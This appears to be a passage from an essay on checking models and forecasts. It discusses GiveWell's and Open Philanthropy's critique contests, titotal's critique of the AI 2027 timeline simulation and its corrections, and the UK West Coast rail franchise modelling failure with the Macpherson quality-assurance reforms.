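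The largest expected correction to a named programme therefore came from critics who worked without any promise of payment. That is only one case, and the contest also produced useful smaller points. A GiveWell researcher extracted 100 suggestions from the entries. Some critics proposed things GiveWell was already doing in another spreadsheet. Others criticised a confusing calculation for a malaria charity that GiveWell had already fixed internally without publishing the fix. A sponsor can spare critics this wasted effort by publishing a list of known faults before the contest opens.

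Some entries did challenge GiveWell's judgement calls. Two critiques of its moral weights, the numbers it uses to compare benefits such as saving a life and raising an income, received honourable mentions. Romer and Romer Present also argued that GiveWell should include a study of chlorination that it had left out. GiveWell declined, partly because it found the study's result implausible and partly because including it would have changed the pooled estimate so much. Leaving out a study because of its effect on the answer can be sensible when that answer is hard to believe, but people can also do it to protect an answer they prefer. GiveWell at least stated its reasons openly, so readers can judge them.

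### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for essays on either the probability that AGI would arrive by 2043 or the probability that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of an AGI, assuming one arrived by 2070. Judges gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the underlying concepts.

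The judges were employees of Open Philanthropy, which kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's views. But it published the range of the judges' starting beliefs, from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second.

There were 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists the six winners:

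| Prize | Winner | Main claim or subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its safety training |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals is less than 1% likely by default |
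| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | How often comparable events have led to catastrophe or takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about parameters affects forecasts of AI risk |

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work.

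Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, wrote in reply to a reader that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He also said that the winners were, unsurprisingly, more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest sought the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for paying people to disagree with it, but it had promised six prizes whether or not anyone changed a judge's mind, so the awards show only which entries the judges found most useful. Schukraft accepted that other judges could reasonably have chosen different winners.

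Small changes in the judges' views are hard to interpret. The essays may have been unpersuasive, or the judges may have already heard the arguments or resisted good ones. Open Philanthropy did not publish each judge's probabilities from before and after reading the essays, which would at least have shown whose probabilities changed and on which question.

### Paying for judgement calls

A sponsor who wants critics to look for more than minor mistakes could start by letting someone else judge their claims. Arslan, Google, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy all judged claims against their own work or views, and a sponsor who pays for each valid claim saves money by rejecting them. An independent judge removes that incentive. But a judge who knows the field well may share its assumptions, and one from another field may be impressed by a clever argument that specialists have already answered. Authors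 can also ignore the ruling if the judge, like ERROR, can only recommend a correction.

A bounty could also pay according to how far a critic moves the headline result. Suppose the toy model's author starts from 3.7 years and pays $1,000 for every year of movement. A critic who changes the doubling time from four months to seven earns about $2,700. One who also raises the milestone to 20,000 hours and lowers the starting horizon to 12 minutes earns about $6,000. This would encourage critics to combine the most extreme values they could defend. If the author paid only for changes she adopted, she would save about $6,000 by refusing all three.

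When a bounty depends on how far a correction moves the result, it also depends on who reports first. In the debt paper, restoring the excluded years raised estimated growth by 1.4 percentage points if no other error had been corrected, but by only 0.3 points if the slip and the weighting had already been fixed. The same discovery would therefore earn nearly five times as much if it were reported first. A critic who showed that two large, doubtful assumptions happened to cancel out would earn nothing.

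A reward for the strongest rival model would encourage critics to question the original model's structure, as McGuire, Dupret and Plant did when they replaced constant benefits with decaying ones. Building a model takes longer than checking a formula, so a small prize would mostly attract people who had already built one. The judges might also prefer the rival closest to their own views. The sponsor could require entrants to start from the original model, change one choice at a time and report the forecast after each change. Readers could then see which choices made the winning forecast differ from the original, even if they disagreed with the judges about which model was better.

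## The outside critique of the AI 2027 timeline model

AI Futures has also offered a bounty, which critics claimed for finding mistakes in its best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which an American company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

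Eli Lifland of AI Futures and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the simulation that supported the date. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Hundreds of people saw drafts of the project, a forecasting company made a parallel forecast, and outsiders later examined the code.

### How the April 2025 model worked

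The simulation had two versions. The simpler one extended METR's time-horizon trend, much as the toy model does:

1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, about where the best public model stood in early 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, because he wanted to allow for the difference between METR's test tasks and real jobs.
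3. Draw the length of the first doubling at random, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9.
4. Choose the shape of the curve. In 45% of Lifland's runs each doubling took 10% less time than the last, in another 45% the doubling time stayed constant, and in the remaining 10% progress slowed down.
5. Add some months for making the coder cheap and fast, then shorten the whole period to reflect AI's help with AI research.

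The second version, which the authors preferred, first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then ran a shorter time-horizon calculation and added several delays that the authors estimated directly.

With Lifland's numbers, the simpler version gave a median date of August 2027 and the more complex one gave December 2028. His own median was 2030, partly because he suspected the model contained mistakes.

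### Readers, a parallel forecast and a bounty

AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks many people who read the text before publication, including Carlsmith, Cotra, Greenblatt, Sempere and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. But some of them read only part of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said he had read a little piece in draft, although the authors had sent him the whole website. The number of reviewers is therefore poor evidence that anyone had checked the simulation, and it was published with several mistakes.

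FutureSearch's forecasters made the parallel forecast using their own numbers and got a median of 2032. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) gives some of their reasons for expecting slower progress. Experiments can take weeks or months, leading companies may care more about consumer revenue than about automating their own research, and a longer timeline gives governments more chances to intervene.

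AI Futures put FutureSearch's forecast in the graph at the top of its write-up, beside Lifland's and Jurkovic's. Readers could see that other informed people, using different numbers, expected superhuman coders about five years later. But FutureSearch co-authored the timeline forecast and worked within the same model, so its result did not test the model's structure or code.

AI Futures offered a bounty of $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast so much that they would have written the story very differently. It also offered $2,500 for a good rival scenario and invited people who disagreed with a forecast to bet on it. The authors judged the claims themselves.

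The forecasters had published their code, so critics could test how the model behaved. The most thorough critic was a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He had planned to ignore the project and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading. His critique grew almost as long as the write-up it criticised.

### Forty-five months for any number of doublings

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, turned the authors' description of the accelerating curve into an equation. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. Call the total for all of them S. Multiplying every term by 0.9 produces the same list without its first term, so subtracting one list from the other leaves 4.5 months:

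S − 0.9 × S = 4.5

S = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 45. As in the accelerating toy model, every milestone falls within that limit, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029 wherever it starts. These are the times before any allowance for AI's help with research, taking a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
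|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user tried the nanosecond version in the published code. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get quicker as AI becomes more capable, they must have been much slower when AI was much weaker. This is a good answer. Under the same 10% rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

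It does not address the other end of the curve. Lifland set his threshold 80 times as high as Jurkovic's because he was cautious about METR's tasks. With a constant doubling time, the higher threshold delays the superhuman coder by 28 months, but on the accelerating curve the delay is less than eight months. A reader who saw "10 years" in the list of assumptions could easily have thought the forecast was more conservative than it was.

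The 10% was fixed in the code, although the simulation drew most other quantities at random. The result depends heavily on this number. With Lifland's threshold, a 5% reduction gives 51 months and 15% gives 28. Titotal called it "crazy" to leave out this uncertainty, and Lifland had already added it in an update that reached the website that June.

### A bug that a backcast revealed

The most expensive slip was in step 5. The simulation needed to know how much AI was speeding up research at each point between 2025, when the authors put the multiplier at about 1.1, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when Lifland put it at 8.5. Halfway there, the code took the geometric mean of the two:

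√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the part of the multiplier above one:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

So for much of the simulated period, AI sped up research far more than he intended.

Titotal found the problem by running the formula backwards in time. The formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had written that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. It also put the multiplier for 2022 well below one, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed progress. Titotal thought the authors had picked an unjustified equation, but Lifland explained that the code did not do what he wanted and accepted that he should have caught the error. Correcting it moves the median date back by nine months.

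Re-running the model would have reproduced the published figures, including the effects of the bug. Someone rebuilding it could have chosen either formula because, as Lifland conceded, the write-up was too imprecise to show which one he had intended. Running the model over past years exposed the bug because the output contradicted what the authors had said they believed about the past.

### The write-up and the graph

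Titotal also accused the authors of misdescribing their own code. In the second version of the model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best human. The simulation did not use the result. It used dates that each forecaster had supplied, and the two forecasters' ranges differed from the curve's and from each other:

| Source | 80% range for matching the best human on RE-Bench |
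|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |

At first titotal called this a falsehood and wrote that the authors had left their dates out of the write-up. He apologised after they pointed him to a table containing the dates, but he still thought readers would assume the fitted curve drove the simulation. The authors agreed that this was unclear and added a clarifying sentence. They denied misrepresenting anything, since two different forecasts could not have come straight from one curve.

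The authors had reported that changing the curve's upper limit made little difference, but they had tried only limits from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target score of 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never reach the target, though that limit would also have meant assuming that AI could never quite match the best human. Like IIASA's test of doubling every electricity cost, the authors' sensitivity analysis could not have overturned the result.

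The graph that accompanied the story had more problems. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the timeline model used 10%. The graph placed the newest AI model at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results fitted the curve badly. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the simulation and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. Meanwhile, two of AI 2027's authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, had shared versions of the graph to show that new AI models were landing on their predicted line.

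The team later found another bug in the graph and apologised for it. They also compared the published curve with a typical run of the simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The published curve was higher for 2025, so new AI models that matched it were ahead of the simulation, and a correct graph would have made the evidence for fast progress look stronger. An author who wanted to oversell the forecast would not have chosen that mistake, though leaving out the two oldest models did make the curve look better.

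### Six curves through the same points

METR's data did not determine the shape of the time-horizon curve. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 data points, and both fitted almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months by then.

He then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and worked out when they would reach the two authors' thresholds:

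| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, at the recent pace | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's numbers | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster trend since 2024 continues unchanged | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration that fits all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 continues unchanged | 2031 | 2035 |
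| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of them and declined to offer his own forecast. The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit well on their own blog.

This table reveals more about the model's hidden choices than the bug report does. It shows which choice drives the date and which way AI 2027's choice leans, and it gives defensible alternatives. The AI 2027 write-up had disclosed the mixture of curves but had not explored any of this as plainly.

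### The authors' case for their choices

The AI 2027 forecasters defended the accelerating curve with two main arguments. First, an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. A constant doubling time never produces one, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must speed up at some point. Second, long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these for a one-year project can reuse them on a two-year project, so later doublings may need less new ability than early ones.

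The AI 2027 team admitted that their thinking had been underdeveloped in April 2025, and that one argument in the write-up, about companies releasing models sooner after training, was wrong. Titotal had pointed out that it actually implied slower progress. Even so, the team concluded they should have given acceleration more than 45%.

Their arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't establish when it should begin or how strong it should be. Lifland later tested the curve against his intuition. He estimated how hard successive doublings would be, and only then looked at what his estimates implied. He expected substantial acceleration only once tasks took weeks or months, and concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he found no equally simple curve that did better.

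Titotal wanted a simpler model with firmer evidence behind it. The authors answered that a bare extrapolation leaves out AI's effect on AI research, which they considered too important to ignore. A forecaster who omits this effect from the model will still adjust for it by intuition, and nobody can inspect that adjustment. This is a good reason to put judgement into a model, as long as readers can tell which parts are judgement.

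The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish. Titotal objected to people making life decisions based on "shoddy toy models", and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. If they ignore AI because the future is too uncertain, they are in effect assuming that it won't disrupt a legal career soon. He is right that refusing to forecast doesn't avoid the decision, and an imperfect published model at least gives critics something to correct. Titotal's complaint about presentation is stronger, because the timeline forecast had no clear warning about how much of it was guesswork. The authors have since added one.

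In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that the authors had tuned the model's free parameters to support their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He had also hesitated to add a warning in case it led readers to dismiss the forecast, and acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning.

Testing the code could not have produced that admission. But the admission doesn't specify which parameter was tuned or how far the tuning moved the date, and there is also evidence that the model influenced the modellers' beliefs. Kokotajlo had moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the second version of the model. The model would not have changed the modellers' minds if they had only been using it to justify beliefs they already held.

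### What the corrections did

In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median. Lifland later added that it might. AI Futures paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic who had found problems in the model.

| Correction to the time-horizon version, with Lifland's numbers | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fix the research speed-up bug alone | Median nine months later |
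| Make all the fixes and improvements | Median moves from August 2027 to November 2029 |
| The same, for the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 | Falls from about 55% to about 30% |

The full shift of 27 months includes Johnson's points, some less direct effects of titotal's criticism, and a few small changes the authors came up with on their own. They called corrections of this size normal in a young field and pointed out that 30% was still a serious possibility. Both claims are reasonable, but most readers of the original forecast had no way of knowing that it could move by more than two years without any news about AI.

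AI Futures replaced the model in December 2025. The new one first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will match the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how fast AI could improve itself. With median parameters, the old time-horizon version had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got quicker. The new model predicted December 2031. AI Futures divides the five-year difference roughly like this:

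| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mainly for time-horizon growth | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it reaches the superhuman coder stage | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item includes both the old bug and an unintentional assumption that further improvements in AI software never got harder to find. This assumption was built into the old model's structure and brought its forecast date forward.

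The new model still depends on the disputed curve. When Kokotajlo switched it to a constant doubling time and left his other numbers alone, its date for full automation of coding moved from 2029 to 2034. Kwa's simpler model, which gave a date in the early 2030s, avoids this dispute because it doesn't use time horizons.

Several newspapers reported the new dates as a long delay to the predicted apocalypse. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the newspapers compared two different things. In April 2025 the authors had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, because a long tail of late dates puts the median after the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Two years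 of Lifland's shift came in July 2025, and he attributes them partly to the corrections to the model. The authors admitted that they had contributed to the confusion by not reporting their old medians very prominently.

### The forecasts meet 2026

During 2026 the forecasts moved closer to the original dates again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

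In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to automated coding, and people strongly disagreed about how much the trend should accelerate. Titotal had criticised both judgement calls 14 months earlier.

They added two other methods, one based on AI revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the second, Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to 20 times unaided speed. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people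 chose the numbers for all of them.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the forecasters' minds again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's numbers, their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that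 large by then below 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Outsiders can't fully check the new evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. He thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, and argues that automating AI research would not show that AI can soon outdo experts in every other field. Naam compares the original AI 2027 curve with the length of tasks that AI handles at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the curve more than 100 times too high, although by another measure events have moved faster than the scenario.

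If a company builds a superhuman coder in August 2027, the faulty model with Lifland's numbers would have given the right month, and the corrected one would have been more than two years late. That would mean the bug had happened to cancel out other errors that made the forecast too late, not that it was a good estimate of how AI speeds up research. Similarly, if no such coder exists by 2035, that will not prove titotal right about the curve, because the April 2025 model always gave some chance of a late date.

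## Quality assurance of government models after the West Coast rail failure

Titotal examined the AI 2027 simulation on his own initiative, two months after it had reached a large audience. A government about to sign a 13-year contract can't wait for a volunteer to check its model. It needs quality assurance, a standing duty to check models before anyone acts on them, with a named person responsible for each one. Unlike a red team's job, which ends when it hands in its findings, this duty lasts as long as the organisation uses the model.

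Britain developed its system for quality-assuring government models in response to an expensive failure. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after discovering that it had misread its own model. Officials had also overruled the model's output, which checking the model would not have prevented.

### What the loan was for

Virgin had run the InterCity West Coast trains between London and Glasgow since 1997, and in 2012 four companies bid for the next franchise. Sam Laidlaw, the Department for Transport's lead non-executive director, investigated what went wrong. *The Laidlaw Inquiry* (Department for Transport, 2012), his interim report, explains that each bidder forecast its revenue, subtracted costs and a profit margin, and promised the government the rest each year. The department chose between bids mainly on the total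 value of those payments.

A bidder could therefore win by forecasting more passengers than it would get. By the time the shortfall became clear, the bidder might have taken years of profit, and the company holding the franchise would have few assets of its own. The collapse of National Express's East Coast franchise had already shown this danger.

The department's main protection was a subordinated loan facility, money that the bidder's parent company promised to lend if the franchise ran into losses. A third party had to guarantee the loan. Taxpayers carried the risk if the loan was too small, but if it was too large, bidders would cover the cost of the capital by offering the government less.

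### A model with a second job

The department sized the loan with its GDP Resilience Model, which it had built to test a scheme for protecting operators from recessions. The scheme would refund 80% of the revenue operators lost if the economy fell well short of forecast. The model simulated 500 paths for the economy and counted how often an operator would default under the scheme.

According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the department had no method for calculating the loan when it invited bids in January 2012, and no time to build a suitable tool. So it planned to use the model like this:

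1. Adjust the bidder's revenue and cost forecasts to levels the department and its technical advisers, Atkins, thought realistic.
2. Run the adjusted forecasts through the 500 scenarios.
3. If the operator defaults in more than 4.4% of them, which is 22 scenarios, add a loan and run the model again.
4. Keep raising the loan until defaults fall to 4.4%.

Laidlaw's final report, *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (Department for Transport, 2012), could not establish who had decided to reuse the model, or exactly when. Nobody ran extra checks on the model, although its output could now force a bidder out of the competition.

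Officials never showed bidders the model because they worried that its construction and assumptions would not stand up to a challenge. Instead, they issued a one-page "ready reckoner" based on its results. A bidder with a 5% profit margin could absorb £160 million of downward adjustments without a loan if they were spread evenly over the franchise, but only £70 million if they came mostly towards the end. The loan would be 60% of any adjustments above these limits, so adjustments of £300 million would require a loan of £84 million in the first case and £138 million in the second.

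Bidders could do this arithmetic, but they did not know what adjustments the department would make. Virgin and others kept asking for more information. In March, senior officials decided to keep the model private and accept the risk of being sued. Laidlaw points out that even the full model would not have let bidders predict their loans exactly, because the adjustments came after they had submitted their bids. But sharing the model would have given four companies with a lot of money at stake a reason to look for mistakes in it.

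### Real money, nominal money and a disputed number

The model converted its inputs to 2010 prices but never converted the result back. Officials read the result as nominal pounds, the amounts people would pay in each future year. With inflation at 3%, it would take £143 in 2022 to buy what £100 bought in 2010, so a loan meant to cover losses that far ahead would fall well short.

The loan calculated for First Group, the eventual winner, was £252 million. The National Audit Office reports that correcting for inflation would have raised it to about £355 million, 41% more. Laidlaw puts the understatement at nearly 50%, and notes that its size depends heavily on when an operator is likely to default. The ready reckoner contained the same error because officials had derived it from the model.

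A judgement call had a larger effect. The model needed an elasticity, which sets how strongly rail revenue responds to the economy:

change in revenue = (change in GDP)^elasticity

The department sized the loans using an elasticity of revenue to GDP of 1.4, following a new edition of the industry's forecasting handbook. It adjusted the bids using 1.8, from the edition then in official use. If GDP ended up 10% below forecast, revenue would be 13.7% below forecast with an elasticity of 1.4 and 17.3% below with 1.8. The refund scheme assumed 1.4, so it would return 80% of 13.7%, or about 11% of forecast revenue, ignoring the band of small changes for which it paid nothing. The operator would still be short by 2.7% of forecast revenue in the first case and 6.3% in the second.

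A seemingly small difference in elasticity had a large effect on the loans. Laidlaw's accountants, Ernst & Young, found that with an elasticity of 1.8, some loans would have had to be two to three times as large as those the department requested. With the loans it did request, operators might have defaulted in about 30% of scenarios instead of 4.4%.

Using 1.4 was defensible, because it came from newer data and the department adopted that edition of the handbook for general use in August 2012. But an internal paper, probably from January 2012, warned that a stronger link between the economy and rail demand would require loans that bidders were unlikely to be able to provide. Officials therefore had a reason to avoid 1.8 that was unrelated to its accuracy.

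The dates are evidence against the simplest version of that suspicion. A senior committee approved 1.4 for the refund scheme in December 2011, apparently before anyone had decided to use the model for loans. The awkward result may still have discouraged officials from reconsidering the figure. Two smaller inconsistencies between the model and the franchise contract also weaken the suspicion, because they made the loans slightly too large rather than too small.

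### The meeting of 27 June

On about 20 June 2012, officials told Virgin to expect a loan of £72 million. Two days later, Atkins noticed that First had assumed unusually strong growth in the franchise's opening year, which raised its forecast revenue in every later year. Atkins thought the evidence supported about two thirds of this assumption and advised applying that share to every bid. The change improved Virgin's outlook enough that it no longer needed a loan, while First's requirement rose to £252 million.

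Fourteen officials met on 27 June to settle the figures. They required £40 million from Virgin and £190 million from First, which was also putting in £10 million of equity.

Laidlaw's team interviewed all 14 and could not get a consistent account of why. Some worried that a larger loan would drive First out of the competition. Some thought it odd to ask Virgin for nothing when the two bids carried similar risks for the first ten years. They had also told both companies what to expect. These concerns are understandable, but the department's guidance had promised bidders a calculation. Someone whose identity is redacted in the published report advised those at the meeting that they could use their discretion, and nobody mentioned the guidance.

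The officials who approved the contract did not learn about this. A July paper for one committee said that First's loan reflected "the view taken by the Department following the risk adjustments". The version for the next committee up said only that the loan reflected "the risk adjustments". Later papers for that committee and the minister said that the loan kept the chance of default to 4.4%.

| What went wrong | Kind of problem | Effect | What could have caught it |
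|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 2010 prices as nominal money | Slip | First's £252 million should have been about £355 million | An audit of the calculation |
| Using 1.4 for loans but 1.8 for bids | Judgement call, applied inconsistently | Some loans would have been two to three times as large at 1.8 | A reviewer who compared the model with the guidance |
| Setting the loans by discretion | Decision made outside the model | First's loan fell to £190 million and Virgin's rose from nothing to £40 million | An approver who saw both the calculated and the final figures |

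Quality assurance of the model should have caught the slip. It could also have revealed the two elasticities, but it could not have settled which was right. The third problem would have arisen even with a perfect model.

Laidlaw saw no evidence of bias against Virgin, but he called this a qualified view. His team did not have a full search of officials' emails, and the department had told it not to ask about their "mindset". He also sat on the department's board, so his inquiry was less independent than it could have been. It was a good investigation of what happened, but these limits meant it could not determine officials' motives.

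The department announced First as the winner on 15 August. Virgin sued on 28 August, the day before the contract was due to be signed. While preparing the department's defence, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers found the inflation mistake, and the minister cancelled the competition on 3 October. Staff and advisers alone had cost £8.9 million by December, almost half of it for the reviews that followed. Sherman (2012) put the running total at £55 million in *Taxpayer hit for £6m more in rail bid fiasco*, and a parliamentary committee estimated at least £50 million in the UK Parliament's *Reform of the rail franchising programme inquiry*.

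### The Macpherson review

The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out how departments checked their other models. For his *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (HM Treasury, 2013), departments identified just under 500 "business critical" models, whose failure could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. The Department for Transport had 16% of them, more than any other department. Forecasting and financial evaluation each accounted for 23%.

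Nearly all the models had some testing by their developers, review by a colleague and version control. About a third had a formal audit. Outsiders could examine the outputs of around half, but few of the models themselves were public.

The departments supplied these figures, which show only whether a type of check took place. Officials told Laidlaw that colleagues had also reviewed the GDP Resilience Model, but he found no documents showing what they had done. The model could therefore have counted as peer reviewed despite still containing the inflation mistake.

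Macpherson made eight recommendations:

1. Check the inputs, method and outputs of every business-critical model in proportion to the risk, and report it openly if there is no time.
2. Make suitably specialist staff responsible for developing, using and checking these models.
3. Give each model one senior owner throughout its life, and tell decision-makers what checks it has had.
4. Have each organisation's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, confirm in the annual report that a suitable system is in place.
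5. Produce a plan by June 2013 for the culture, staffing and controls that good checking needs.
6. Produce a plan by the same date for guidance and documentation.
7. Set up a group to share good practice across departments.
8. Assess progress after 12 months.

The third measure, a senior owner for each model, would have made the most difference to the West Coast competition. The owner must confirm that the checks were appropriate, that users understand the main assumptions, and that they are using the output properly. The owner must also confirm that the model suits any new use, and nobody with that duty approved the GDP Resilience Model for its second use. An owner who cannot sign off a model must stop its use until the problem is fixed. The owner need not be a modeller, but must be senior enough to take responsibility.

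Macpherson wanted the number of checks to depend on the model. A simple, low-stakes spreadsheet might need only the first few in this table, while a complex model behind a major decision might need them all. The last column applies the checks to the West Coast model.

| Check | What it involves | What it might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | The builder's own tests, such as a parallel version or a sense check | The inflation mistake, if the parallel version kept track of prices |
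| Version control | A separate label for each version | Which version had produced the loan figures |
| Periodic review | A fresh look at whether the model still suits its purpose | The change of purpose |
| Internal peer review | Criticism from a colleague who did not build the model | The inflation mistake or the two elasticities |
| External peer review | Criticism from an outside expert | Objections to the choice of 1.4 |
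| Internal or external audit | A formal check by auditors | The inflation mistake, very probably |

One kind of audit checks whether all the calculations are correct, which takes a lot of work but may be needed only once. The other checks whether the results look reasonable and has to be repeated each time somebody uses the model. HM Treasury recommends considering an external audit when a model's use has changed, when staff have recently changed, or when the people involved may all think alike. The first two conditions certainly applied to the West Coast model.

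Publishing a model opens it to the widest scrutiny. The energy department's 2050 Calculator lets people try out ways of cutting Britain's emissions. The department put it online with all its assumptions, and experts around the world checked it for free. Macpherson accepted that departments might keep procurement models private to protect their commercial position. That is a fair reason for secrecy, and a better one than the transport officials' fear that bidders would find fault with the model.

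### The AQuA Book

The group that Macpherson recommended wrote the first edition of the AQuA Book in 2015. That edition had separate roles for commissioning, carrying out and assuring analysis, and the current edition adds an approver.

Separating these roles would have helped with the West Coast loans only if the approver had known how officials reached the final figures. The committees that approved the franchise asked whether the department had followed its published process, and the project team assured them that it had.

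The Government Analysis Function published the current edition in July 2025. It covers the whole process of producing analysis, including how people commission and use it. This is a sensible response to the West Coast failure, where the worst decisions came before and after the modelling. The *Quality assurance maturity model* (2025), updated that September, helps departments assess how well they follow the guidance.

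It is harder to say whether the models themselves have improved. Macpherson counted types of checks, and departments' assessments of their own procedures don't measure the quality of the models either. A better test would be for outside auditors to re-examine a random sample of models that had already passed quality assurance, and publish how many serious mistakes they found and which assumptions could reverse a decision.

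### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors had a similar concern in 2011, a year before the West Coast failure. In guidance known as SR 11-7, they asked banks to subject their models to effective challenge, which they said depended on the critics' incentives as well as their competence and influence.

The West Coast competition had plenty of competent critics. Atkins raised concerns at least three times about how the department tested bidders' solvency and sized the loans. Eversheds, the department's outside lawyers, questioned the use of discretion within days of the June meeting. But neither firm was responsible for making sure senior officials heard its concerns, and the lawyers believed the department would not reopen the decision. Officials told Laidlaw they felt inhibited about raising problems, partly because some of their seniors seemed unwilling to listen. The pressure to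 finish on time also gave everyone on the project a reason to keep quiet.

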